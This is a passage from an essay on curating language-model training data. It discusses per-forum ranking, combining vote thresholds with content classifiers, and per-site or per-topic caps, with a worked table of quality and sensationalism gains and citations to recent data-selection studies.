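A builder can also rank texts only against others from the same forum. A high minimum score for all forums could entirely remove a small forum about local history, but taking the top tenth of each forum would keep its highest-scoring posts. This would help small countries and minority interests more than any adjustment to individual votes.

The drawback is that this method admits the best tenth of a hateful forum as well as the best tenth of a scholarly one. A dataset builder would have to exclude unsuitable forums first, as Ai2 did for Dolma.

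Li and colleagues ranked the ELI5 answers behind the DataComp-LM filter within each thread, which is a partial test of such ranking on training data. But they did not compare it with choosing the same number of answers by raw score, so its value remains unclear.

### Adding a content check

Votes and a content check can work together if a low vote minimum removes ignored text and the content check then selects for writing quality. The earlier bell-curve example illustrates the benefit. In that example, votes had a correlation of 0.3 with writing quality and 0.5 with sensational appeal. Suppose the content check has a correlation of 0.5 with writing quality and none with votes or sensational appeal. Each rule in the table keeps 10 percent of the texts, and the gains are in standard deviations.

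| Rule | Gain in writing quality | Gain in sensational appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by votes | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Top half by votes, then the top fifth of those by the check | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Top tenth by the check alone | 0.88 | 0 |

The combined rule is much better than votes alone. But adding votes to a check this accurate improves writing quality by only 0.06 and brings back some sensationalism. Votes would be more useful with a weaker check. If the check's correlation with quality were 0.3, the combined rule would gain 0.66, compared with 0.53 for the check alone.

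A low correlation between votes and the check is realistic, at least for the tweets that Xing and colleagues studied. An AI check would also introduce the preference for explicit reasoning that Zhang and colleagues found. Checking for specific faults, such as a headline that the article doesn't support, might reduce that preference.

The DataComp-LM filter is again the closest test on training data, but the experiments did not separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the classifier. A direct test would be to train a model on each of the three selections in the table.

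### Limiting each site or topic

Capping the number of documents from each site would reduce the dominance of a few publishers. A limit of 10,000 per site would cut the share of OpenWebText that comes from its ten largest sites from about 10 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. Blogging platforms would need a separate limit for each writer.

A cap on each topic counters a different distortion. In the earlier scandal example, a builder could restore the original share of 5 percent by limiting scandal articles and taking more of the others. But the cap would not change how scandal articles were chosen, and the most lurid ones might still be favored.

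Experiments on variety give some support to such limits. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate texts on 11 properties, including coherence, concision, correct language and factual accuracy. They found that the highest-scoring text was more uniform than text drawn from a wider range of scores, and that training on the highest-scoring text produced worse models.

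Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so He and colleagues combined them into new scores that were statistically independent. They then took the top texts on each of four such scores, and the four selections hardly overlapped. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each selection. Their individual results on five tests average 66.3 percent for this method, 63.2 for random text and 60.0 for the texts with the highest average across the four scores. (Two of these averages differ slightly from the ones printed in the paper.)

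This method selects for different qualities instead of limiting topics or sites, so it doesn't test a cap. *Olmo 3* comes closer by ranking pages within each topic, but it ranks them by a classifier's score, not by votes. To test a cap on popular articles, a builder could train one model on the most upvoted articles overall and another on the most upvoted articles from each site and topic, then compare the models' test scores and their knowledge of the society the articles describe.
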